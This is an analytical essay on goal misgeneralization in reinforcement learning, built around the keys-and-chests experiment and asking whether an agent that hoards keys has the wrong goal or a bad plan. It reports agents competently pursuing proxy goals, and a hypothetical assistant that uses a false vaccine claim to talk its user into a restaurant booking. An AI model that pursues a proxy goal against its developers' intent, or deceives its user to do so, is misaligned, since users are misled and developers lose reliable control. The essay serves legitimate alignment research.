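# Wrong subgoal or wrong goal? Diagnosing agents that pursue the means instead of the end

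## Goals, subgoals, plans and two ways to fail

When an artificial agent fails at a task, the fault can lie in its goal or in how it pursues that goal. The two are hard to tell apart in a small maze game called keys and chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on maps where keys were scarce, then moved it to maps where keys were plentiful. It kept collecting keys it had no use for. The agent may still be pursuing chests but planning badly, or training may have made keys its goal. Both explanations fit much of its behaviour.

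### Rewards, returns and the goal hierarchy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and a reward function written by the designers scores the result. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule by which it chooses actions from observations. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. A reward r that arrives after t steps therefore adds γᵗ·r. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a chest 100 steps away is worth about 90% as much as one the agent can open at once, which gives the agent only a weak reason to avoid detours.

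Training covers only some of the situations an agent will meet. Designers typically freeze the policy after training, so the reward no longer corrects the agent's behaviour. What the agent does in unfamiliar situations then depends on what the network happened to learn, and very different lessons can fit the same training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats a goal as a reward function. A proxy goal, in this sense, is a second reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. For example, where keys are scarce, opening chests mostly means finding keys, so "collect keys" is a good proxy for "open chests".

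The trouble arises because keys are also a means to the intended end. Most tasks are layered in this way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical software assistant that arranges Alice's social life. Alice used to meet her friends over dinner, so the assistant learned to book restaurants. The end is for Alice to see her friends in the way she prefers. A restaurant table serves that end, and finding a free evening and making the booking serve to get the table. This ordering is a goal hierarchy, and each layer is a level. An agent's terminal goal is what it pursues for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal, such as getting the table or the key, is a state the agent pursues because it helps with something further.

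Now suppose a pandemic arrives and Alice would rather meet by video call, but the assistant keeps booking tables. If it doesn't know that her wishes have changed, it is pursuing the right goal by an outdated means. This is a planning error, and telling the assistant about the change should correct it. If booking restaurants has become its terminal goal, telling it will make no difference. Shah and colleagues settle the question by stipulating that their assistant knows Alice prefers video calls. It still tries to talk her into going to the restaurant, using a false claim about vaccines. We can't stipulate what a trained network knows, so we need evidence to diagnose real agents.

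### Competent failure and plain failure

Researchers divide agents' failures in new situations into two kinds. In capability misgeneralization, the agent loses the competence it showed in training. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made much the same distinction in 2018, calling the first kind of failure benign and the second malign.

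Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which moves through a three-dimensional landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner bot that knows the order often goes ahead, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they swapped the partner for one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its past reward. In this second case, it did far worse than an agent acting at random.

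Langosco and colleagues suspect that goal misgeneralization is the more dangerous of the two failures, because an agent that has kept its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one risks only accidents.

### The first definition: agents and devices

Their formal definition requires a way to recognize when a system is competently pursuing some goal, which they take from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method is to explain the same behaviour in two ways and compare how well each explanation predicts it. The first treats the system as an agent, which has a goal and mostly takes the best steps toward it. The second treats it as a device, which maps inputs to actions by a fixed rule such as "wall ahead, turn right". A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, a strong Go program is easier to predict as an agent trying to win, and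 a thermostat is roughly a borderline case.

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization, on this definition, if it earns low reward in the new environment and if, on average over its behaviour there,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ (tau) is a trajectory, the record of what the system met and did in one run. The left side is the probability of that record on the assumption that a goal-seeking agent produced it. Since nobody knows in advance which goal, the formula takes a weighted average, or mixture, over a list of candidates:

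p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

R runs over the candidate reward functions. The prior η_agt(R) is the weight each one gets before anyone has looked at the behaviour, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The right side of the inequality has the same form, with fixed policies d in place of goals:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

After observing the behaviour τ, we can also use Bayes' rule to rank the candidate goals, because the new weight of each goal R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), the probability of the behaviour given that goal times the goal's prior weight.

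Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. They scripted four kinds of path for this check, without any training. In the table, a lower score means the explanation fits better.

| Scripted path | Score as agent, −log p_agt | Score as device, −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
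| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it crosses one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula correctly classifies the second path as goal misgeneralization and the third as a capability failure. But the setup made these cases clear-cut, because every candidate goal was a single square and none was a means to another in the way a key is a means to opening a chest.

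The verdict also depends on which goals the observer considers. In one demonstration by Orseau and colleagues, a shape on a grid heads for a magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and ends at a green one. If the observer allows each agent only one goal per run, the path scores 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device, and the lower score wins, so the verdict is "device". If agents may switch goals midway, the agent score falls to 30.3 and "agent" wins easily. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability, relative to the observer's background knowledge.

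A further gap, which bears directly on the key collector, is that clumsy pursuit of a goal can satisfy the inequality. In another demonstration, the shape takes 66 steps to reach a blue balloon when 36 would do, and it still counts as an agent (72.0 against 83.5). If an agent pursues the intended goal but loses enough reward through clumsiness, it fully meets the formal definition, and a bad planner with the right goal is labeled a case of "goal misgeneralization". This can hardly be intended, since Langosco and colleagues also say that the agent must appear to optimize a different reward. Separating the two cases therefore depends on ranking candidate goals, and they concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For keys and chests, they proposed a goal that fit the behavior they observed, without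 computing a ranking.

### The second definition: capable of the intended task

Shah and colleagues close part of this gap. They require that, in the new setting, the agent is capable of the intended task and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. Capability is a weaker requirement. An agent is capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well, for instance by rewording a prompt or adding a little training, and could do so quickly compared with teaching it from scratch.

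They call this notion of capability provisional and illustrate it with a toy example. A flight-booking assistant scores flights using three weights, for price, number of stops and night travel. Anyone allowed to change the weights can make it pick the most expensive flight, so it is capable of that. It is not capable of picking the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that records them.

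The capability requirement excludes agents that could not have done the intended task, which Shah and colleagues would class as capability failures. The natural test for the key collector is to train it briefly on maps with plenty of keys. If it soon learns to stop at the keys it needs, it was capable of the intended task all along. But we can't tell from this test what the extra training changed. It may have weakened a terminal goal of having keys, or it may have corrected a poor rule about how many keys to gather before turning to the chests.

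### Which level is "the goal"?

Both definitions depend on a task description that someone else must supply. The first uses a list of candidate reward functions, and the second uses the task the behaviour is supposed to solve. Neither includes a rule for choosing the level of that description. If an observer writes "gather keys", the key collector performs very well but has the wrong goal. If the observer writes "open chests, gathering keys for the purpose", it has the right goal but wastes time.

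The sphere-visiting agent can be read in the same two ways. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as imitating the demonstration. But throughout training, following the partner was also a means of finding the right order, so one could say the agent stuck to that means after the evidence indicated that it no longer worked.

The definitions are partly meant to allow this. Shah and colleagues note that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and they do not require that the agent represent a goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues classify the key collector under "instrumental goals" and describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", which combines two levels of goal. This is probably good enough for someone who only wants to predict the agent's next move.

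### Why the label matters

It is less satisfactory for someone who has to repair the agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, groups risks by the remedies they call for. A mistake is a harm the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The remedies are more capable systems, testing and gradual deployment. Misalignment is harm the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Its remedies are better oversight, training that holds up in new situations, and monitoring. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases the model has learned as a kind of instinct, so a mere habit of grabbing keys might count as misalignment.

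The two diagnoses call for different fixes to the key collector. If it plans badly, an engineer might give it a longer lookahead or a better transition model, the part of a planner that predicts what follows from an action. If keys are its terminal goal, the same upgrade could just make it collect keys more efficiently. The usual remedy for a wrong goal is to change the training situations so that pursuing the proxy no longer brings high reward. For the sphere-visiting agent, its developers suggested training with a wider range of partners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose training maps where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. If the agent is pursuing a proxy goal, the chosen maps will tend to be distinguishing maps, where pursuing the proxy scores clearly worse than pursuing the intended goal.

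Running an agent on the same task many times does not by itself show whether it has the wrong goal or the wrong subgoal, because either can make it fail consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) run language models repeatedly on the same task and split the error into squared bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which differs between runs. When they averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini on a set of hard science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. They associate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. But a planner with the right goal also fails in the same way every time if it follows a fixed bad rule, such as "first get every key".

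Developers of language-model agents already sort failures along these lines. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) uses six error categories, including one for misreading the user's goal, and a single failure can fall into several. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) sorts more than 3,600 failed runs and separates pursuit of a wrong objective ("alignment") from faulty reasoning from correct premises ("logic"). Its judge's labels agreed across repeated runs with a kappa of 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is evidence that the labels are stable but only weak evidence that they are correct, because a judge that always interpreted behaviour at the same level of the hierarchy would be just as consistent.

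The two failures sometimes share a remedy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose targets for themselves and then plan toward them. Such an agent needs the capability to judge whether and how it can reach a proposed target. Improving this capability also makes the agent less likely to favour a bad target, so it reduces both capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization. An engineer could therefore reasonably try this repair on such an agent before diagnosing the failure.

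## The keys-and-chests experiment

### Barnett's proposal

Matthew Barnett designed the game in 2019, a few days after another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, suggested building a small "mesa-optimizer" to study. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Barnett looked for the simplest setting in which such a system would visibly pursue the wrong thing.

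The agent moves around a grid with walls. It picks up any key it steps onto and can carry any number of keys. Any key opens any chest, and both then disappear. Stepping onto a chest without a key has no effect, and chests don't block the way.

In training, chests far outnumber keys. Barnett hoped the agent would learn the simple rule of collecting as many keys as possible, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. Barnett also suggested keeping training episodes short enough that the agent almost never ran out of keys to fetch. The agent would then have little practice at leaving keys behind to look for a chest, which is what the test requires.

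The test maps reverse the ratio. Barnett predicted that the agent would spend all its time collecting keys and earn no reward, and compared this to the human appetite for calories. Calories were scarce while humans were evolving, and people still crave them now that food is plentiful, sometimes so much that it harms their ability to reproduce. One reader of the proposal added that sunlight and company used to be abundant and are now scarce, and many people miss them without making much effort to get them. The chests are more like sunlight and company than like calories. An agent that found chests everywhere in training may never have learned to seek them out, so it could fail the test even if it had no particular preference for keys.

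To score the result, Barnett also proposed putting the agent in a much larger maze than any it had trained on, with plenty of keys. If it navigated the maze and gathered many keys but opened few or no chests, that would count as goal misgeneralization. To strengthen the evidence, researchers would write two reference agents by hand, one that collects keys optimally and one that opens chests optimally, and see which one the trained agent resembled more. For example, on a test map with ten keys and five chests, the chest opener needs only five keys and has no reason to detour for a sixth. The key collector takes the shortest route through all ten keys and opens only the chests it happens to cross.

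Some readers doubted that this comparison would reveal a mesa-optimizer, since a very simple policy might also collect keys. The reply was that a close match with the key collector would be striking evidence of misalignment either way. Another reader asked why internal search mattered, since goal misgeneralization is dangerous without it. The comparison is also weak at distinguishing a wrong goal from a bad plan, because both reference agents are optimal and neither models an agent that seeks chests clumsily.

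### The objection about what the agent can see

One commenter raised a more practical objection. If the agent sees the whole map, it can fairly easily discover a good policy: go to the nearest key, then to the nearest chest, and repeat. That policy works just as well when keys are plentiful, so the agent would pass the test and the demonstration would fail.

The commenter expected a different result if the agent saw only the five-by-five patch of grid around it and remembered where it had been. Such an agent would have to explore, and its best policy in training would be to pick up any key it sees and, while holding a key, open any chest it sees. This works as long as the training maps always show the agent a chest between one key and the next, because it will have used the first key before it reaches the second. On a test map full of keys, an agent following this policy would go from one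 visible key to another without looking for chests, though it would still open a chest it came across.

This prediction is milder than that of Barnett, who expected no reward at all. It also describes how an agent could hoard keys without preferring them to chests, just by following a rule about what to do with whatever is in view. The commenter recommended running both versions, but the published experiment covers only one, apparently the one in which the commenter thought hoarding less likely.

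### Training the agent

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first reported the experiment, which grew out of the AI Safety Camp research programme. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a revised version of that report. The team adapted the game from Heist, an arcade-style game in Procgen, a benchmark that generates a new layout for each map. In the original Heist, the player steals a gem from behind a network of locks in up to three colours, using matching keys scattered around the map, according to the Procgen documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*. The adapted version has interchangeable keys and chests instead.

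The agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much return will follow from each situation. Actions that turn out better than this estimate become more likely, and PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 generated maps for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. With so many maps, the agent was unlikely to succeed by memorizing routes.

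The agent's network had no memory and its only input was the current frame of the game, so it could not keep count of the keys it had picked up. But it could read the count from the frame, because the game draws the agent's inventory as a row of key icons in the top right corner.

The agent probably saw the whole map. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that Procgen's "memory" setting crops the view in Heist, but Langosco and colleagues list the "hard" setting for their experiments. If the adapted game kept the usual full view, the agent hoarded keys even though that view was supposed to prevent hoarding. A full view makes the better policy easier to find, but training on maps where keys were scarce gave the agent little reason to prefer it.

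The training maps had twice as many chests as keys, and the test maps had twice as many keys as chests. This ratio is the only change Koch and colleagues describe, so they seem to have left out the much larger maze that Barnett wanted as a test of competence. They do not give the number of objects on a map. (When Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game in 2025, they used three keys and ten chests, or the reverse.)

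In the paper's other games, the proxy goal matched the intended one perfectly during training. In a platform game, for example, the coin always lay at the far right end. The match is imperfect in keys and chests, because an agent that gathered keys but avoided chests would get no reward. The agent therefore had to learn to open chests at least some of the time.

### What the agent did

On the test maps, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. The paper's main text describes the agent gathering every key before opening "the last chest", while a caption in the 2021 version says "any remaining chests". The agent opens chests in both descriptions, so Barnett's prediction that it would earn nothing was too strong. The surplus keys bring no extra reward, and the detours to fetch them delay the reward from the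 remaining chests.

The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the key icons in its own inventory display, leaving one or more chests unopened. The icons appeared in the image the agent saw but were outside the maze, so it could never pick them up. It may have had little chance to learn this in training. Chests were plentiful there, so the agent soon used each key and the display seldom filled up. On a test map it carried many keys at once, and the display filled with icons of the object it had learned to approach.

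This behaviour fits a competent key collector poorly, since an agent stuck in front of the icons collects no keys either. It suggests that the network responds at least partly to the sight of a key, whether or not the agent can collect it. How often this happened therefore matters a good deal, but Koch and colleagues report no rates, writing only that the agent hoards keys "routinely" and chases the icons "occasionally". They also do not report how often the agent, once it had all the keys, went on to open every remaining chest.

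### How much reward the agent lost

The appendix's one graph for this task shows the average return over the course of training, with separate curves for the training and test maps. Langosco and colleagues describe the test reward as "much lower".

Delay alone is unlikely to explain a large gap, since the discount factor reduces reward only slightly over a detour. If the curves show the undiscounted sum of rewards, a detour lowers the total only if the agent runs out of time. So either the agent left many chests unopened, or the test maps offered less reward to begin with.

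It is easy to overlook that an agent's reward may drop because the test map allows fewer chest openings. The most chests an agent can open is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. A training map with ten keys and twenty chests allows ten openings. A test map with ten keys and five chests allows only five, so even a perfect agent would earn half as much as in training. On a test map with twenty keys and ten chests, a perfect agent would earn the same as in training. Both test maps have the paper's 2:1 ratio of keys to chests, so we can't tell from the ratio alone how much of the drop is the agent's fault.

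Barnett's optimal chest opener would have shown how much reward the trained agent lost by hoarding keys. It earns the highest possible score on the test maps, so the loss is the difference between its score and the trained agent's. The optimal key collector would have shown how many chests an agent opens if it only opens those on its route. Koch and colleagues cite Barnett's proposal but don't report results for either reference agent, in the main text or the appendix. The graph therefore shows that the trained agent did worse on the test maps, but not how closely it resembled a pure key collector.

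### Why keys?

The team's description of the agent as a key collector that sometimes visits chests is based on watching it play. In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues justify the description using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. The caption in the same version makes the slightly stronger claim that the agent values keys more than chests, which is harder to infer from the order in which it visits them.

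When Koch and colleagues revised the paper, they added a possible reason why the agent learned the proxy. Collecting keys correlates with opening chests in training but is "less sparse", meaning that the agent has more chances to succeed at it, and frequent successes are easier to learn from than rare ones.

This argument has some merit, but the difference in frequency is probably modest. Each opened chest uses up one key, so the agent must pick up at least one key for every chest it opens. An unskilled agent may pick up several keys and never use them. A skilled agent on a map full of chests uses nearly every key it finds, so the two counts are almost equal. The advantage of keys as a signal should therefore be largest early in training, before the agent has learned to use them.

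Picking up a key earns no reward, so it is also unclear how the signal would reach the actor. It could plausibly come through the critic. While keys are scarce, holding one means that a reward is probably close, so the critic should learn to raise its estimate when the agent gets a key. That rise would reinforce the steps that led to the key, even before the agent opens a chest. On a test map, the same rise would be a mistake once the agent held enough keys for all the chests. The team didn't check whether the critic makes this mistake, and they tested what it had learned only on CoinRun, the platform game with the coin.

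Two other conditions on the paper's general list of what makes a proxy likely also seem to fit: the proxy is simpler than the true reward, and the true reward is hard to predict without the proxy, which is itself easy to predict. Stepping onto a key always yields a key, but stepping onto a chest yields a reward only if the agent has a key. These are reasons to expect some attraction to keys, but they don't show how the trained network weighs keys against chests.

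It is also unclear how far the result depends on the particular training run. Koch and colleagues describe "an agent" and give no spread across repeated runs on this task. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examines another experiment from the same paper, in which a maze agent must choose between an object of the familiar colour and one of the familiar shape. The researchers simplified the maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours of graphics-processor time to about 40 minutes. They varied the random seed, which changes both the network's starting weights and its training maps, and plotted each agent's preferences against its capabilities. Trained agents needed 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so a strong preference could be distinguished from wandering. Training keys-and-chests agents with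 different seeds and comparing them in the same way would show whether hoarding and icon-chasing occur in the same agents, or whether some training runs produce one without the other.

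## Four readings of the key collector

Langosco and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several random seeds, so hoarding is probably not a quirk of one training run. But a wrong goal, a bad plan or a simple reflex could each produce consistent behaviour across runs, and at least four accounts of the agent fit the published description.

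### Keys, chests, both or neither

Keys may be the agent's terminal goal. The agent would then open chests only because they lie in its way, since stepping onto a chest while holding a key opens it automatically. The goal would have to be picking up keys rather than keeping them, because an agent that aimed to keep its keys would avoid chests, which training would not have rewarded. An agent that aims to pick up keys has no reason to visit a chest after it has taken the last key, and no reason to avoid one.

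Alternatively, chests are the goal and the agent has a bad plan for reaching them. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) described the experiments on an online forum, where the commenter adamShimi suggested a slightly different reading: "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". The commenter also asked whether the agent went on to open all the chests when it didn't get stuck at its inventory, but no one replied.

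This plan would have done well in training, where chests outnumbered keys two to one. An agent that gathered all the keys never picked up a useless one, and it lost only a little time by leaving the chests for later. A false belief could have the same effect. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to its understanding of the reward. On the training maps, an agent could safely assume that every key would eventually open a chest. If it still relied on that assumption on the test maps, it would have the right goal but a false belief about its environment.

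The agent may also value both keys and chests for their own sake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the proxy goal in their version of the game this way, with a reward of w for each chest and 1 − w for each key, where w lies between 0 and 1. An agent that can't look far enough ahead to foresee the chest a key will open may well open more chests if it likes keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy for it.

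The essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* distinguishes an AI that cares about one concept, even a faulty one, from an AI with a jumble of drives that happened to balance on the intended target during training. It criticizes *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) for calling both goal misgeneralization. In keys and chests, two drives would balance during training because keys were scarce. Once keys are plentiful, the same two drives make the agent collect far too many keys.

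Finally, the agent may have no goal, only learned responses to images that look like keys. Its network has no memory, so its next action depends only on the current picture. The network could still work out a new plan from each picture, but it could also have learned a crude rule such as "move toward the nearest key shape, or toward a chest if there is none".

 

The agent's habit of chasing its inventory icons is the best evidence for this account, but it isn't decisive. A person who likes apples may reach for a wax one, and an agent that wants keys could mistake a picture of a key for a key. The agent keeps trying long after a person would give up, but a network without memory has no record of its failed attempts, so its persistence is weaker evidence of a reflex than it looks.

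### One detour, three verdicts

Suppose the agent holds three keys, three chests remain, and it walks 20 steps out of its way for a fourth key. It has the wrong goal if an observer describes its goal as getting keys, and a bad plan if the observer describes its goal as opening chests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* takes the first view, describing the agent as competently collecting many keys, most of which were no longer useful. But if the observer describes the agent as moving to a visible key, nothing has failed, because the agent does on the test map what it did in training and only the reward has changed.

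People can also agree about what the agent does but label it differently, because they apply the word "goal" at different levels. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* ties capability misgeneralization to how well an agent reaches the targets it sets itself, and goal misgeneralization to whether those targets are valid. By that standard a surplus key is a bad target, so fetching it counts as goal misgeneralization even if the agent wants the key only to open a chest. Someone who reserves "goal" for the terminal goal would call the same detour a planning error.

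Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, treat this as a general problem of granularity, in which an observer must tell an agent with one goal from an agent with the same goal plus an extra condition. Their examples include winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. For the key collector, the two goals might be "get a key" and "get a key while there is still a chest to use it on". The extra condition nearly always held in training, so the agent's behaviour in training could hardly distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version of this limit. If two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, the result may be a capable agent that pursues the unintended goal and does very badly outside training.

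Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for this game. They concede that precise definitions of the candidate goals would help, but object that such definitions are impractical outside toy examples. Keys and chests is a toy example, and an experimenter can take away the chests and watch what the agent does. "Gets keys" implies that this should make little difference to the agent's interest in keys, while "opens chests, using keys" implies that it could make a large one. So the choice of level is partly an empirical matter, though whether to call an error at the level of keys an error in the "goal" is still a matter of convention.

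The original experiment did not aim to settle this. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour and consider it enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. Their follow-up tests covered only CoinRun, where they checked whether the agent was heading right or towards the end wall. Rohin Shah, whose paper supplied the second definition of goal misgeneralization above, commented on the forum post that the agent collects too many keys, a summary that leaves its goal open. He singled out CoinRun as the particularly clear example of capabilities surviving when the objective had not.

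### What a surplus key is worth

It is tempting to look for signs that the agent values keys. But an agent that wants only chests will value keys too, because it can't open a chest without one. Let h be the number of keys it holds and c the number of chests it can still reach. Then, for an agent that cares only about chests and plans well,

value of one more key ≈ γᵈ if h < c, and 0 if h ≥ c

where d is the number of steps until the extra key would open a chest. Up to the number of chests left, each key is worth nearly a whole chest. Beyond that number it is worth nothing.

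Evidence that the agent runs toward keys, or that its critic's estimate rises when it picks one up, therefore fits a chest goal as well as a key goal as long as h is below c. The telling quantity is the value of a surplus key. Training maps offer almost no chance to observe it, since chests outnumber keys there. (A surplus can still arise if walls cut off some of the chests.)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a rough measure of this kind. They found the proxy goal difficult to define for keys and chests, so they tracked the average number of keys the agent carried. Their test maps have at most three reachable chests, and they took carrying more than three keys as a sign that the agent overvalued collecting them. This is a sensible way to detect hoarding, but it doesn't identify the cause, because an agent that plans to collect all the keys before opening any chests would carry just as many.

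Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a brief detour to collect several keys can pay off if it lets the agent open later chests sooner. For example, imagine a corridor in which the agent holds one key, a second key lies 2 steps behind it, and two chests stand 5 and 6 steps ahead, so neither key is surplus. If the agent goes forward first, it opens one chest at step 5, walks back for the key and opens the other at step 20. If it goes back first, it opens the chests at steps 9 and 10. With γ = 0.999, the return is 1.975 for going forward first and 1.981 for going back first, so even an agent that values only opening chests should get the key first.

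It would be better to measure how many extra steps the agent will walk for one more key, and how that number changes as h rises past c. If the agent values only chests and plans well, the number should fall to zero once it holds enough keys. If it values only keys, the number should not drop at that point. If it values both, the number should fall but stay above zero. If it only responds to images, the number should depend on what is in view and hardly at all on how many chests are left, unless the extra inventory icons distract it.

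The critic's estimate is a second way to assign a value to surplus keys. But jbkjr and Langosco note that the agent doesn't use this estimate directly when it chooses an action. The critic could therefore correctly assign a surplus key a value of zero while the actor still went to fetch it.

### A detour that costs two per cent

How much an observer can learn from seeing the agent fetch surplus keys depends heavily on how much the agent loses by making the detour. In an invented example, the agent holds enough keys and is 5 steps from the last chest. Opening the chest earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, as in the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Two surplus keys lie off the route, and fetching them adds 20 steps. The agent would pick up the keys at steps 8 and 16 and reach the chest at step 25.

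The detour reduces the value of the chest from 0.995 to 0.975 with γ = 0.999, and from 0.590 to 0.072 with γ = 0.9.

Now assume that the agent is noisily rational: it usually takes the better option, but it makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A standard way to express this is logistic choice,

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (V_detour − V_direct)))

where each V is the return from that route, judged by the agent's own goal. The number 10 is the sharpness. A higher value makes the agent more reliable. For an agent with the key goal, each key counts as 1 and the chest as 0.

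| | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chest, going straight there | 0.995 | 0.590 |
| Value of the chest after the detour | 0.975 | 0.072 |
| Chance of the detour if chests are the goal | 0.45 | 0.0056 |
| Chance of the detour if keys are the goal | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Odds for the key goal after one detour | about 2 to 1 | about 180 to 1 |

The odds in the last row assume the observer initially considered the two goals equally likely. When γ is 0.9, a single detour is strong evidence for the key goal. When γ is 0.999, the detour reduces a chest-seeking agent's return so little that the agent would take it about half the time, so seeing it barely changes the odds. Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. both used 0.999.

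Seven such detours would raise the odds to about 260 to 1 if each were an independent mistake. But the bad plan that adamShimi described doesn't produce independent mistakes, because an agent that always gathers every key first will take the detour every time, exactly as a key collector would. The odds of a key collector over an agent with that plan stay at 1 to 1, however many detours the observer sees and whatever the discount factor.

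The result also depends on the kind of mistakes the observer allows for. Langosco and colleagues assumed in their grid check that at each step the agent takes either the best action or, with some probability, a random one, and they averaged over all such probabilities. Suppose instead that one action in five is random, with four directions to choose from. On an open grid, a chest-seeking agent would have to step away from the chest ten times to collect both keys, and each of those steps has a probability of only 0.05. The odds in favor of the key goal would then run into the trillions, even though the detour loses only 2% of the value of a chest, because the odds under this model depend on the number of wrong steps and not on the lost reward. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) compares noisy choice with short-sighted planning as explanations of an agent that wastes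 its keys, and finds that the choice of model also affects which goal an observer infers.

The example also shows how little the agent needs to value keys to go and collect them. At γ = 0.999, an agent that values both objects and never makes mistakes will take the detour if a key is worth more than about 1% of a chest to it. At γ = 0.9, a key would have to be worth about 84% of a chest. So the agent in the experiment doesn't necessarily value keys more than chests just because it collects all the keys before the last chest. It may value keys only very slightly and lose almost nothing by fetching them.

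Errors that lose the agent little reward therefore can't settle what its goal is. It is much more informative when the agent passes up keys it could easily have collected. If the agent in the example had gone straight to the chest at γ = 0.999, the odds against a pure key goal would have been more than 100 million to 1, because a key collector would give up two keys by doing so and gain nothing. If the original agent ever left reachable surplus keys behind and went to open the last chest, those episodes would be stronger evidence about its goal than any number of detours.

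### Observations that would separate the accounts

The easiest check, which adamShimi asked for, is to see what the agent does after it has taken every key. This needs only recordings of the existing agent. If its only goal is to pick up keys, it should have no preference for the remaining chests and might wander. The published description suggests that it goes on to the chests at least some of the time, which counts against a pure key goal but not against the other three accounts.

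It would also help to observe what the agent does on a map with no chests, when surplus keys carry a penalty, and with surplus keys after it has opened the last chest. The table shows what each account predicts.

| Account | All keys taken, chests remain | No chests on the map, or none left | Surplus keys at a high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys are the goal | No preference for chests | Collects keys | Pays for them |
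| Chests are the goal, with a bad plan | Opens the chests | Has no reason to collect keys, but may do so from a fixed plan | Refuses, if it weighs costs at all |
| Both are valued | Opens the chests | Collects keys | Pays up to a limit |
| No goal, only learned responses | Does whatever the image triggers, probably approaching chests | Approaches keys | Approaches keys unless the price changes the image |

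A map without chests cannot separate the four readings if the agent collects the keys, because an agent that wants chests loses nothing by collecting keys there. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the problem with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so random wandering looks the same as searching for it. The test is informative mainly if the agent ignores the keys, which would be hard to reconcile with a goal of collecting keys. However, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a key with no use in the task still influenced a language-model agent's behaviour.

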